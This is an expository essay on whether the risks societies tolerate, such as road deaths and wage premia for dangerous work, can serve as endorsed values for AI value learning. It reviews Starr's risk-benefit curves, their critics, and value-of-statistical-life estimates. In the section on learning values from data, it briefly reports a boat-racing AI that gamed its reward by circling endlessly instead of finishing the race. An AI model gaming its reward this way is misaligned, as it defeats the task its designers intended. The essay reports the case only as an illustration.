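# Can tolerated risk levels be read as endorsed values in AI value learning?

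## The question and the argument for answering yes

Every society lives with a measurable amount of harm from its roads, power stations, medicines and workplaces. Since the 1960s, risk analysts have argued over whether those amounts show how much harm people find acceptable in return for the benefits. The argument now matters for artificial intelligence because many developers no longer specify by hand what an AI system should value. They have the system infer it from data about people, which researchers call value learning, and some of that data concerns the harm people live with. The question is whether such a system should take a long-standing death rate as a sign of how many deaths people think the benefits are worth, and then act on that number.

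### One death for every 91 million miles

Road deaths are the easiest case to work with because governments count them carefully. The U.S. Department of Transportation, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), estimated that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, estimated in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* that 16,750 people died from January to June 2026, down from 17,175 in the same period of 2025. The rate fell from 1.05 to 1.02.

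The World Health Organization (WHO) put worldwide road deaths at 1.16 million in 2025 (*Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed*, 2026). The separate Global Burden of Disease study put them at 1.34 million in 2023, with nearly 51 million injuries (Adhiambo, *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually*, 2026). WHO gives no worldwide rate of deaths per distance travelled, so the American rate has to be used instead.

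The 2025 rate is equivalent to one death for about every 91 million miles driven. Americans know, at least roughly, that driving kills people, and they still drive more than three trillion miles a year. A system that observed only this might conclude that, at least for Americans in 2025, 91 million miles of trips to work, school and the shops are worth a life.

It might also conclude something quite different, because the death rate can change quickly and differs between groups. According to *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), by the transport research group TRIP, the rate rose from 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles in 2019 to 1.34 in 2020 and 1.38 in 2021 before falling again. An observer has to decide whether the value Americans place on a life changed by a fifth in a year or whether conditions on the roads changed. In 2024, motorcyclists died at a rate of 28 per 100 million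 miles, which TRIP calculates as 36 times the rate for people in passenger cars. About 21 percent of the dead in 2025, or 7,677 people, were walking or cycling, and they may have had none of the benefit that drivers got from driving.

On the day governments adopted a new United Nations declaration on road safety, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said, "All road deaths are preventable and none are acceptable." The declaration aims to speed up work towards an existing target of halving road deaths and serious injuries between 2021 and 2030. People live with more than a million road deaths a year, but their governments have committed, on paper, to reducing that number.

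### Tolerated, accepted, acceptable, endorsed

In ordinary English, "acceptable risk" can mean several different things, and this ambiguity causes much of the trouble. A tolerated risk is a level of harm that persists in a society, whatever the reason. The level of road deaths in the United States is an example, and would be even if every driver hated it. An accepted risk is one that people have chosen or agreed to bear. An acceptable risk is one that it is justified to let people bear.

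In *Acceptable Risk*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1994) distinguishes tolerated risk from accepted risk with an example. Regulators often cap the risk to anyone who lives at the boundary of an industrial plant, say at a one-in-a-million chance of death. The same cap covers a middle-aged employee who lives by the gate because the housing is cheap and the commute is short, and a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant opened next door. Both live with the same tolerated risk, but only the employee has accepted it.

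Accepted risk also differs from acceptable risk. Someone who knowingly takes a lift home from a drunk friend has accepted a risk that hardly anyone would call acceptable. Conversely, a patient who arrives at hospital unconscious cannot accept the risk of surgery, but surgeons operate anyway, and most people think the risk is justified.

Fischhoff adds the complication that people choose courses of action and accept the risks that come with them. A driver who sets off knowing the dangers has accepted them in the context of that trip. The same driver might take a bigger risk to pass a slow car, or a smaller one by postponing the drive home until well after the bars close, if waiting is little trouble. A level of risk that seems fine in one activity can look horrendous in another. Fischhoff would rather drop the phrase "acceptable level of risk" because people so easily lose sight of the context.

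British regulators drew a related distinction. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), the Health and Safety Executive wrote, "'Tolerability' does not mean 'acceptability'." To tolerate a risk is to be willing to live with it for certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and to keep reducing it where possible. To accept a risk is to take it more or less as it is. Toleration in this sense requires more than that a harm persists, since a harm can persist without anyone being willing to live with it or confident that it is controlled.

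An endorsed value is a value or tradeoff that people would stand by when informed and given time to reflect. People can act on a tradeoff for years without endorsing it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships. The choice looks the same from the outside whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure, but on reflection the person might defend it in one case and regret it in the other.

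Researchers can infer people's preferences from what they do (revealed preferences) or from what they say when asked (expressed preferences). A commuter who speeds every morning but tells a survey that safety matters more than saving time has a revealed preference for saving time and an expressed preference for safety.

### Learning values from data

Value learning can be understood as an answer to a problem with writing goals by hand. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, the designer specifies a numerical reward and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. A slightly wrong reward can produce very wrong behaviour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a system that was rewarded for its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. It got a high score by circling endlessly without finishing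 the race.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer instead supplies examples of behaviour, and the algorithm looks for goals that would explain it. Suppose the examples are thousands of car journeys in which drivers speed up when they are late and slow down in fog. A goal that puts some weight on arriving quickly and some on not crashing explains these journeys better than either aim alone, because drivers who cared only about speed would not slow down in fog, and those who cared only about not crashing would not drive at all. Once a system has the ratio between the two weights, it can apply that ratio to journeys that none of the drivers made.

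Developers train chatbots in a similar way. People pick the better of two answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards the kind of answer they pick. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. Most of the papers never defined values and used preferences as a stand-in. Smart and colleagues trace this to the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that an observer can infer an agent's values or goals from its behaviour.

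Revealed preference is one of several targets a designer could choose. Gabriel distinguishes it from instructions, intentions, ideal preferences, interests and values, and argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. The choice of target would hardly matter if what people do always matched what they would endorse, but whether they would endorse the risks they tolerate is in dispute.

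### The seven steps

The case for reading tolerated risk as endorsed value draws on risk analysis, economics and machine learning. It takes seven steps to get from a death rate to a machine's decision.

1. Analysts can measure the harm and the benefit of activities, and the measurements show a pattern. Chauncey Starr's 1969 study of technological risk was the pioneering attempt. The Health and Safety Executive later drew up a rough ladder of yearly risks of death: 1 in 100 for someone who climbs rocks solo for five hours every weekend, 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining, 1 in a million from a gas fire or explosion at home.

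2. The levels persist because people chose them. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on British roads when the Health and Safety Executive wrote, and it observed that this knowledge made people cautious but did not keep them off the roads. Each person could decide whether the benefit was worth the risk.

3. People agree with the levels when asked. If surveys and behaviour lead to about the same number, it becomes harder to put the behaviour down to ignorance or a lack of options.

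4. People would choose the same levels from another starting point too. Someone who grew up with half the road deaths and much slower journeys, and who then got the offer of American roads, would take it.

5. What people accept is also acceptable. If informed adults have settled on a tradeoff between mobility and safety, it is right to let them live by it, and right for others to use it when they act on those people's behalf.

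6. A learning system can recover the tradeoff from behaviour. Given enough choices between speed and safety, an algorithm can work out the harm weight, λ, which is the number by which a decision maker multiplies the probability of a harm when weighing it against benefits.

7. The tradeoff carries over to what AI systems do. A system can use the λ it learned from drivers in decisions that no driver ever faces. Or its designers can turn the observed level into a harm budget, an upper limit on expected harm that the system must respect while it pursues its goal.

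Step 1 concerns only tolerated risk. Step 2 reclassifies it as accepted risk, and steps 3 and 4 are meant to show that the acceptance would survive some information and reconsideration, as an endorsed value must. Step 5 makes an openly moral claim. Many uses of behavioural data require much less than this. For example, a navigation app that predicts which route drivers will take needs only measurement and inference, not a judgement about whether the drivers are right.

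A system that makes decisions for people needs all seven steps of the argument. For example, a system that plans deliveries for an entire country might consider switching from next-day to same-day service, which would add 910 million miles of driving a year and, at the 2025 rate of deaths per mile, about ten deaths. A designer who accepts all seven steps can let the system give those deaths the weight implied by people's own driving, because people already make the same trade every time they drive to the shops, but a designer who doubts any step will want another reason for accepting the deaths.

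### Why the argument attracts

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the fact that people bear the consequences of their choices about risk. A driver who slows down in fog arrives late, and a miner who takes a more dangerous job for better pay may die from it. People risk nothing by answering a survey, so they can say that no amount of money is worth a life and still drive without a seat belt. This is a good reason to look first at people's actual sacrifices when trying to learn what they will give up for safety.

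Asking people directly is also hard. Fischhoff considers the most direct method, asking every citizen whether they are satisfied with how a technology affects them, and rejects it as unworkable. An informed judgement about risks and benefits takes an intensive interview, some pollutants reach everybody on the planet, and nobody can interview everyone about everything. Fischhoff does not trust experts to guess the answers either, because they meet the public irregularly and lead different lives. By contrast, records of behaviour already exist for millions of people.

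An acceptable level of risk is, in Fischhoff's words, "perhaps the most widely sought quantity in the management of hazardous technologies". Engineers could design to it. Regulators could argue about values once, when they set the standard, and leave their technical staff to check compliance mechanically. AI developers want such a number too, and they also worry about imposing their personal morals on their users. Deriving the number from the public's own conduct seems to avoid this.

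The last attraction of answering yes is that an AI cannot avoid all risk, so it needs some way to weigh it. "There is no such thing as 'nil risk'," the Health and Safety Executive wrote, and even people who stay at home run some risk from house fires and do-it-yourself accidents. An AI dispatcher ordered never to add to anyone's chance of dying could not send out an ambulance, because ambulances sometimes hit people. It has to put some finite weight on a death, and road statistics, which are already published every few months, could supply that weight.

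## Starr's measurements of technological risk, and what a second look found

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, searched American accident statistics for the kind of pattern that step 1 of the argument depends on. In his 1969 paper, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he assumed that society had arrived at acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and its social costs by trial, error and correction. If so, an analyst can measure these balances and then estimate how much risk the public would put up with from something new, such as nuclear power.

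The analysis needs two assumptions, which *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes from Starr's original paper. The first is that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns in deaths caused by technology. The second is that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to support predictions. If they don't, an analyst can describe how Americans of the 1960s traded safety for mobility, but can't tell what their children would want from a technology that didn't exist yet.

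### Deaths per hour and dollars per year

Starr measured risk in deaths per person-hour of exposure, which is the number of deaths from an activity in a year divided by the total hours people spent exposed to it. For example, the solo climbers on the Health and Safety Executive's ladder of risks climb for five hours every weekend and have a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year. They climb for 260 hours a year, so their risk is about 38 deaths per million hours. Dividing by every hour of the year would give only about 1 per million. Starr's unit measures how dangerous an activity is while people are doing it. For electric power, he treated everyone as exposed all the time.

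Starr measured benefits in dollars per person per year. For voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, he used the average participant's spending. For involuntary ones, he used the activity's contribution to the average person's income. For electricity, he reasoned that economic output goes together with energy use and that about 35 percent of the energy used in the United States went into generating electricity. From this he estimated that without electricity the country would lose about $1,000 of output a year for each American, or nearly a quarter of national output per head.

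Spending is a sensible first estimate of a benefit, but only a minimum, because people don't usually pay more for something than they think it is worth. Of two hunters who each spend $500 a year, one might be about to quit and the other might happily pay $2,000.

### A cube, a thousandfold gap and a yardstick

Starr's best-known result is that the acceptability of a risk seems to be "crudely proportional to the third power of the benefits (real or imagined)". As an equation,

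$$R = kB^3$$

where R is the risk in deaths per person-hour, B is the yearly benefit in dollars and k is a constant. If one activity brings twice the benefit of another, people will put up with eight times the risk.

Starr had two sources for this. In American mining, accident rates rose roughly with the cube of hourly pay. He also plotted risk against benefit for a few other activities, and a cubic curve seemed to fit those too.

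The chart's curve for voluntary activities was about 1,000 times higher than its curve for involuntary ones. Starr inferred that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. "Voluntary" roughly meant that people decided for themselves whether to take part, although Starr put motor vehicles and commercial aviation on the involuntary curve.

Starr also found that people seem to use the risk of death from disease, about one death per million person-hours, as a psychological yardstick for other risks. His evidence was graphs of how technologies spread. Between 1900 and the 1960s, car travel became much safer and far more common. By the time nearly everybody travelled by car, the risk had levelled off slightly below the risk from disease. Starr thought this level probably represented "a true societal judgement" about how much risk the benefits of driving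 were worth.

It is hard to see how the average death rate from disease would work as a yardstick. Disease mostly kills old people, so the average is far above the rate for a healthy 25-year-old driver and far below the rate for an 85-year-old.

Starr also compared the risk of the Vietnam War with the average risk from disease. Assuming that Americans expected some long-range benefit from the war, he found that its risk to society as a whole was close to that average. The risk was much higher for the young men who had to fight. He warned that authorities or dogma can disturb how much risk the public accepts, and the war shows why this warning matters. *Science* published his paper in September 1969, and within a month huge crowds across the country were protesting against the war, which nobody could have predicted from the death rate.

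### The exchange with Lederberg

In a *Washington Post* column on January 10, 1970, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg criticized Starr over nuclear power. Starr had counted about four deaths a year per million-kilowatt power station from all causes connected with conventional electricity. Lederberg understood him to be treating this number as society's own balance of costs and benefits and using it to judge nuclear stations.

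If a nuclear accident causes ten fatal cancers, a nuclear station could have one every two and a half years without exceeding conventional power's four deaths a year. That frequency looks alarming, but the station's owners would object much sooner than the public, because they need it to run for at least 30 years to earn back their investment.

Lederberg replied that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. The same calculation gives a tolerable rate of one accident every 15 months for five cancers and one every 125 years for 500. It also leaves out genetic mutations and injuries to fetuses. Lederberg compared this kind of analysis to the only poker game in town, which people play with shaky data and contrived models because they have nothing better.

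His other complaint was the lack of choice. A householder who worries about electrocution can pay extra for safe wiring and well-maintained appliances, and what people pay for these gives some idea of how much they value safety. Lederberg could not buy extra protection from a nuclear accident in this way, and he was "not sure where [he] could emigrate".

Starr wrote to Lederberg six days later. He said he had tried to describe the historical balance between benefit and risk, and so gain some insight into the values implicit in society's tradeoffs. He had not tried to establish or advocate "social value criteria", or to advocate nuclear power. He described the analysis as approximate and exploratory, and counting deaths as only the first phase of what should become a fuller study. He had included the nuclear example to show that protecting an expensive investment can require more safety than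 the public demands. He thought safe wiring was irrelevant to the comparison because homes use electricity in the same way whatever kind of station generates it.

If household accidents happen equally under both kinds of power, as that last reply assumes, they also shouldn't count towards the number of deaths that a nuclear station may cause. Subtracting any of the four yearly deaths that came from faulty wiring or electrocution at home would make the standard for nuclear stations stricter.

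Starr was right that he had not told anyone what to value, but his claims went beyond measurement. Saying that values are implicit in a tradeoff implies that the people who live with it made it more or less knowingly, and an accident record can't establish that. His nuclear example also used deaths from conventional power as a guide to what society would find acceptable. His work therefore gave readers some basis for thinking he had found the public's standard for safety.

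Lederberg also wrote a short undated memo, *Note on Starr's analysis*, about the theory behind the numbers. He said an economist would expect the value of an activity to equal its cost in money plus the value of its risk. If a hunter spends $500 a year on hunting and would pay another $100 to be rid of the danger, hunting is worth at least $600 a year to that person. Starr seemed to treat the money and the risk as about equal. Lederberg could see no logical basis for this as a general rule, but he granted that in some situations Starr was probably right to deny that the risk far outweighs the money, such as when the danger rises and falls without a visible change in people's spending.

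The memo also notes that, even then, people may not know the risk or think about it rationally. Some people enjoy the risk, so for them the danger is part of the benefit, and an analyst who counts it only as a harm subtracts something that should be added.

### Fitting the same points again

Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen, who worked on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and a research institute in Austria, were struck by how neat Starr's mathematics was, given how many things influence people's attitudes to risk. They took his data from his chart and used a computer to find which power of the benefit best fit the data.

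For voluntary activities, Otway and Cohen found that the best-fitting exponent was 1.8 instead of 3. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had reasonably assigned no benefit to natural hazards, but he had placed that point arbitrarily along the benefit axis. When Otway and Cohen dropped it and fitted a curve to the other three points, the exponent was about 6.

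Suppose a planner wants to know how much risk people would take for a new service that is twice as beneficial as an existing one. Starr's cubic curve gives eight times the existing risk, the re-fitted voluntary curve gives three and a half times, and the re-fitted involuntary curve gives 64 times.

An example with made-up round numbers shows how one point can do this. Suppose electricity is worth $1,000 a year to each person and driving $3,200, and driving is 1,000 times as deadly per hour as electricity. The benefit of driving is 3.2 times as great, and 3.2 to the sixth power is about 1,000, so a curve through the two points has an exponent of 6. Now suppose electricity is worth only $100, while the number of deaths stays the same. The benefit of driving is 32 times as great, and 32 squared is about 1,000, so the exponent is 2.

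A change of this size in the value of electricity is plausible. Otway and Cohen noted that the entire American electricity, gas and sanitation industry had a gross product of $25 billion. Even if all of it came from electricity, that would be only about $100 per person, compared with Starr's $1,000. They didn't claim that either figure was correct. Starr's figure measures what the economy would lose without electricity, while theirs is closer to what people pay for it, and either can reasonably be called the "benefit".

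The tenfold difference also casts doubt on the thousandfold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks, though Otway and Cohen don't make this point. If both curves are cubic, cutting every involuntary benefit to a tenth moves the involuntary curve exactly onto the voluntary one, because ten cubed is 1,000. Starr measured voluntary benefits by what people spend on an activity and involuntary ones by what the activity adds to their income. For electricity, at least, switching from something like the income method to something like the spending method makes a tenfold difference. So part of the gap, and conceivably all of it, could come from measuring the two groups' benefits differently.

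Otway and Cohen had a simpler objection to the gap between voluntary and involuntary risk. Their two fitted curves cross, so the ratio between the risks depends on the size of the benefit, and there is no difference where the curves meet. They thought that people do care about personal control and the chance to avoid a risk, but that any particular ratio was speculative.

Starr also based the cubic relationship between risk and benefit on mining, but most of a miner's wage pays for the work itself, not the danger. Otway and Cohen estimated from wage surveys that coal miners in 1967 earned about $2.00 an hour for their basic services, and treated only the rest as compensation for risk. With that change, the relationship became roughly linear.

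This can be checked with two wages from the range on Starr's graph. Between $2.50 and $4.00 an hour, total pay rises by a factor of 1.6, so Starr's cubic relationship implies that accident rates rise by a factor of 4.1 (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6). The table shows the exponent that would produce the same rise in accidents if an analyst first subtracted a basic wage from total pay, for several values of that wage.

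| Basic wage subtracted | Remaining pay for risk | Rise in pay for risk | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.50 to $4.00 | 1.6 times | 3.0 |
| $1.00 | $1.50 to $3.00 | 2 times | 2.0 |
| $2.00 | $0.50 to $2.00 | 4 times | 1.0 |
| $2.25 | $0.25 to $1.75 | 7 times | 0.7 |

The data on the mines are the same in every row. With an exponent of 3, each extra dollar of pay goes with a larger increase in risk than the last, while with an exponent below 1 the increases get smaller, so the choice of basic wage determines even the general shape of the tradeoff.

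The linear result isn't secure either. The manuals on setting wages that Otway and Cohen consulted attributed no more than 10 percent of total pay to job hazards. On a wage of $4.00 that is at most 40 cents, but subtracting $2.00 leaves $2.00, five times as much. Most of that remainder must be pay for something else, perhaps skill or a stronger union. Larger coal mines also generally paid better than small ones and had fewer accidents, the opposite of what one would expect if wages depended mainly on danger. Two other researchers, Connolly and Mazur, added figures from more mining industries and from various states, and concluded that the data didn't justify inferring a third-power relationship "or any relationship".

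The disease yardstick has a similar weakness. Car travel spread as it became safer, but Americans were also getting richer. While participation grew about sevenfold, disposable income per person grew about fourfold after inflation, so perhaps people bought cars because they could now afford them. Otway and Cohen offered this only as an alternative that the graphs can't rule out, and noted that Starr had never claimed to have shown cause and effect.

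They were just as modest about their own curves. They wrote that they had too few data points to really justify fitting curves by computer, and had done so only to test the cubic relationship impartially. It would be a mistake to replace Starr's exponent of 3 with their 1.8 and 6. They still believed that perceived benefits and costs are related in some way, but doubted that a simple formula could capture the relationship.

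Starr was more careful than many of the people who cited him. He called his results "interesting points" and repeated them in 1971 and 1974 with caveats, which other writers often left out. Otway and Cohen complained that the formulas were turning into "quasi-laws" of human behaviour. Starr commented on a draft of their paper, and he returned to the subject with Chris Whipple in *Risks of risk decisions*, published in *Science* in 1980.

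For step 1, the individual measurements are therefore much better supported than the pattern. Anyone can count road deaths and hours on the road. But an AI system deciding about something new has no death rate to look up, and the pattern was supposed to make up for that.

### Bootstrapping

In *Which Risks are Acceptable?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1979) repeated Starr's analysis with 25 activities and technologies. With that many points, no single one can shift a curve as much as electricity could shift Starr's. But they still had to decide what each point represented. For instance, they left handguns and large construction projects out when they fitted their curves because they couldn't easily classify them as voluntary or involuntary.

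A year later, three of the same psychologists and two decision analysts wrote *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The guide used "bootstrapping" to mean setting safety standards from the risks that society has lived with in the past. A regulator might decide, for example, that a nuclear station is safe enough if it kills no more people than a coal-fired station with the same output. Lederberg thought Starr was setting standards this way, but Starr said he wasn't.

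Bootstrapping has an advantage over calculating the right level of safety from scratch. Over decades, people discover side effects that no analyst foresaw. They complain, sue, stop buying things and vote for new rules, and the level of risk that emerges may reflect all of this. The technical objections concern whether past risks give a regulator any definite standard to copy, not whether that standard would be a good one.

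One difficulty is deciding which years to use. American road deaths per mile rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2021 and have since come back down. A harm budget for the same-day delivery service, which would add 910 million miles of driving a year, would allow between 12 and 13 deaths at the 2021 rate, ten at the 2025 rate, and about nine at the rate for the first half of 2026. An analyst could count only settled periods, on the grounds that society is still correcting its errors in the others, but would then need a way to tell that a balance has settled. A flat death rate isn't enough, because the rate can also stay flat when nobody has the power or the money to lower it.

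Even a settled balance may not last. Otway and Cohen doubted Starr's assumption that preferences last, because technology was changing society so quickly. They also cited the decision theorist Howard Raiffa on the importance of information. People who took up smoking in the 1940s had little idea that it caused lung cancer. Their grandchildren might like cigarettes just as much and still choose differently, so a standard based on behavior in the 1940s would reflect what people didn't know as well as what they liked.

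The unit of risk also matters. Deaths per hour suits skiing, which people do for its own sake, but people usually travel to get somewhere. If flying at 500 miles an hour and driving at 30 were equally deadly per hour, flying would be almost 17 times safer per mile. A regulator who held a new kind of transport to the hourly risk of existing transport would favour slow vehicles, since a fast one could kill far fewer people on the same journey and still exceed the limit. Counting deaths per trip would give a different ranking, particularly for aircraft, because much of the danger is in taking off and landing.

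Starr's results also depend on what counts as one technology. Lederberg asked whether an analyst should lump all knives together or "classify them by length and sharpness of blade", and raised the same question about cars and guns. Motor vehicles were a single point on Starr's chart, but a motorcyclist today is more than 20 times as likely to die per mile as someone in a passenger car. A new three-wheeled vehicle that was ten times as dangerous as a car would look far too dangerous next to cars and fairly safe next to motorcycles. Averaging the two doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on how many people ride motorcycles.

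Finally, an analyst has to decide which features of an activity should change how much risk is tolerable for a given benefit. Starr used only one, voluntariness. Others that might matter are whether the activity can kill many people at once, whether the harm takes years to appear, and whether the people at risk are the ones who benefit. Otway and Cohen add that people often take risks for social reasons, such as prestige, and hardly think about the physical danger. Accident records don't include those reasons.

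Each extra feature leaves much less data in each group. Three yes-or-no features would split 25 activities into eight groups of about three, which is as few as Otway and Cohen had when they got an exponent of 6. But without those features, a standard based on skiing could apply to a chemical plant next to a school. Even with voluntariness alone, the results depend heavily on how the analyst classifies a few familiar activities. Starr counted driving as involuntary, but many people would call it voluntary, and moving it would have left his involuntary curve with only two measured points.

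## When bearing a risk counts as choosing it

According to step 2 of the argument, people choose the risks they live with. The best evidence for this comes from dangerous jobs. Adam Smith suggested in the eighteenth century that employers have to pay extra to fill such jobs. If so, the extra pay shows how much workers want in return for the danger. Starr's use of mining data also relied on this idea, but later economists compared individual workers and tried to separate pay for danger from pay for everything else.

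### From $200 a year to $200,000 a life

Thaler and Rosen (1976), in *The Value of Saving a Life*, studied 907 American men in 37 mostly hazardous occupations. They took the men's weekly wages from a survey and the extra risk of death in each occupation from life insurance records. They used regression to estimate how pay changed with risk among men of similar age, schooling and region. In one version of the analysis, an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year went with $3.52 more a week, or $176 over a 50-week year. Across several versions, the yearly figure was about $200.

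Imagine 1,000 men who each earn $200 a year extra for this risk. On average, one of them will die from it each year. If every man would give back the $200 to be rid of the danger, together they would pay $200,000 to prevent one death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, or VSL, and calculate it by dividing the money by the change in risk:

$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\text{extra pay}}{\text{extra risk of death}} = \frac{200}{0.001} = 200{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

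None of the men agreed to die for $200,000. Linnerooth explains in *Murdering Statistical Lives* (1982) that people will pay more for the same reduction in risk when they are already likely to die, because money is worth little to a dying person who has nobody to leave it to. The division therefore makes sense only for small risks. For a system that counts benefits in dollars, the VSL is the harm weight, λ. With a λ of $200,000, the system would impose an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death for any benefit worth more than $200.

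Thaler and Rosen gave a range of $200,000 plus or minus $60,000, but this only covers the differences between versions of their analysis. The $176 premium has a standard error of $105, so the data can't comfortably rule out a premium of zero. The economist Charles Brown later noted that the premium's size and statistical significance depended on the equation's form and which other variables it included. Another researcher, Rappaport, repeated the analysis and got $2,000,000.

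American agencies now use much higher figures. The Department of Transportation started at $2.5 million in 1993, according to its memorandum *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, sets the figure at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. Inflation explains only part of the difference from Thaler and Rosen, since $200,000 in 1967 would be about $1.9 million in 2025. Americans have also become richer, and men who take dangerous jobs probably mind danger less than most people do.

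The choice of figure matters a lot for the same-day delivery service, which adds 910 million miles and ten deaths a year. At $14.2 million each, the deaths count as a cost of $142 million, or about 16 cents per added mile. At $1.9 million each, they count as about 2 cents per added mile, which a planner might hardly notice.

Two agencies changed their practice in early 2026. On January 12, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles in the air, according to *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program. The EPA said its earlier estimates had often given the public "false precision and confidence". Hubbell and Krupnick reply in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) that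 the agency had published ranges of uncertainty for decades and still puts a dollar value on industry's costs, which are also uncertain. An EPA spokesperson said in a statement carried by the newspaper The Republic that the agency could value people's health without putting a price on it.

In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew 2024 guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. An AI system that took λ from official figures would have picked up both the guidance and its withdrawal, even though Americans were presumably taking much the same risks in March as in December.

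### Does danger pay?

The economist W. Kip Viscusi is the best-known defender of the wage method. In *Risk Within Reason* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 1990), he and Richard Zeckhauser argue that workers can learn about many dangers by watching what happens to their colleagues. Each year, a typical worker had about a 3 in 100 chance of an injury that caused them to miss a day's work, so anyone who had spent a few years in a large workshop would have seen some of these injuries. Zeckhauser and Viscusi also think a democratic society should hesitate to override people's legitimate preferences just because tastes differ, and some people do prefer more money and more danger.

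However, they don't take every existing level of risk as the right one. They would begin with the risks people would choose in a well-functioning market, knowing the dangers and having time to make sound decisions. A level of risk chosen this way is much closer to an endorsed value than to a tolerated risk. Actual wages are evidence of that level only as far as the actual labour market resembles the imaginary one.

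Peter Dorman has argued for decades that it doesn't. Dorman and Boden (2021), in the Economic Policy Institute's *Risk without reward*, say that studies like Thaler and Rosen's leave out important facts about employers and industries, and so greatly overestimate what workers get for taking risks. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who found Dorman's case convincing, complains in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) that a newspaper article on the EPA's decision presented extra pay for danger as a settled fact.

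In Thaler and Rosen's data, the men in riskier jobs earned less on average, and the premium for risk appears only after statistical adjustments. The lower average pay doesn't rule out a premium, because dangerous jobs often require less schooling, but the estimated premium depends on adjusting for the right things. Dorman and Hagstrom (1998) added industry characteristics in *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, and the evidence for a general premium largely disappeared. Their strongest finding was that workers outside unions probably got less pay in riskier jobs.

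Economists have since tried to improve the estimates by following the same workers over time, which controls for differences in ability that surveys don't record. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, writes that this reduced one kind of bias and drew attention to others, and that estimates of the premium have faced "persistent credibility challenges". One problem is that someone who leaves a bad employer for a good one may get a safer job and a raise at the same time, which makes it look as if safety raises wages.

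Readers of Gelman's post pointed to newer studies that they thought had solved such problems, including one of fishing crews in Alaska and one of workplaces that safety inspectors had visited. Dorman replied in the comments that the fishing study didn't properly separate the danger of bad weather from its unpleasantness. But he said he wouldn't be surprised if fishing crews did get extra pay for danger, because the dangers are vivid and well known, and capable workers are probably scarce.

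That concession narrows the dispute. Some workers are paid extra for danger, but it is still unclear how many, and whether their wages are evidence about everybody else. The evidence so far doesn't support using one average wage premium as the price that workers in general put on their lives.

### Knowledge, alternatives, bargaining and cost

Dorman's reasons for treating the fishing crews as an exception are also a good guide to when exposure to a risk shows a preference. The person has to know about the risk, have a real alternative and be able to bargain over the terms. The person who chooses also has to be the one who bears the risk.

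People often don't know how large a risk they are bearing. In Thaler and Rosen's insurance records, elevator operators had more than twice the extra risk of death that police officers had, and waiters had nearly twice. Marvin Kosters, an economist who commented on their paper, would never have guessed this, and the waiters probably didn't know it either. Another commentator, Robert Lipsey, suspected that the records partly measured the habits of people who go into jobs such as bartending. If so, the waiters may have been right about their work, but the "risk" in the equation wasn't the risk of the job.

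Asbestos shows that wages can mislead us about which risks workers accept when a danger takes decades to appear. In 1949, a doctor at the manufacturer Johns-Manville advised against telling workers that their X-rays showed early lung damage, as long as they could still work. In 1964, Irving Selikoff and colleagues reported that 45 of 632 insulation workers in the New York area had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with the six or seven expected from national death rates. An economist who looked at insulation workers' wages in 1950 might have found no extra pay for the risk of cancer, but it would have been wrong to conclude that these men didn't much mind cancer.

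Zeckhauser and Viscusi accept that people can't learn much from experience about carcinogens with long delays and many possible causes, and that people have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million. This is a large gap in the wage method, because disease causes most work-related deaths. Dorman and Boden cite a credible estimate of 26,000 to 72,000 deaths a year from occupational disease in the United States, compared with a little over 5,000 in 2018 from injuries, which are the only deaths the usual wage studies count.

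Even workers who have heard of a danger may not act on it. One reader of Gelman's post quoted a January 2026 news report about workers who cut artificial stone for kitchen countertops. The dust from this work can destroy the lungs. Over six months, safety officials visited more than a hundred workshops and saw nobody wearing adequate breathing protection during the most dangerous tasks. The reader found this baffling but admitted to being constantly tempted to skip the mask just this once when woodworking at home. Dorman thinks denial is common in dangerous work and that needing to keep a job can strengthen it.

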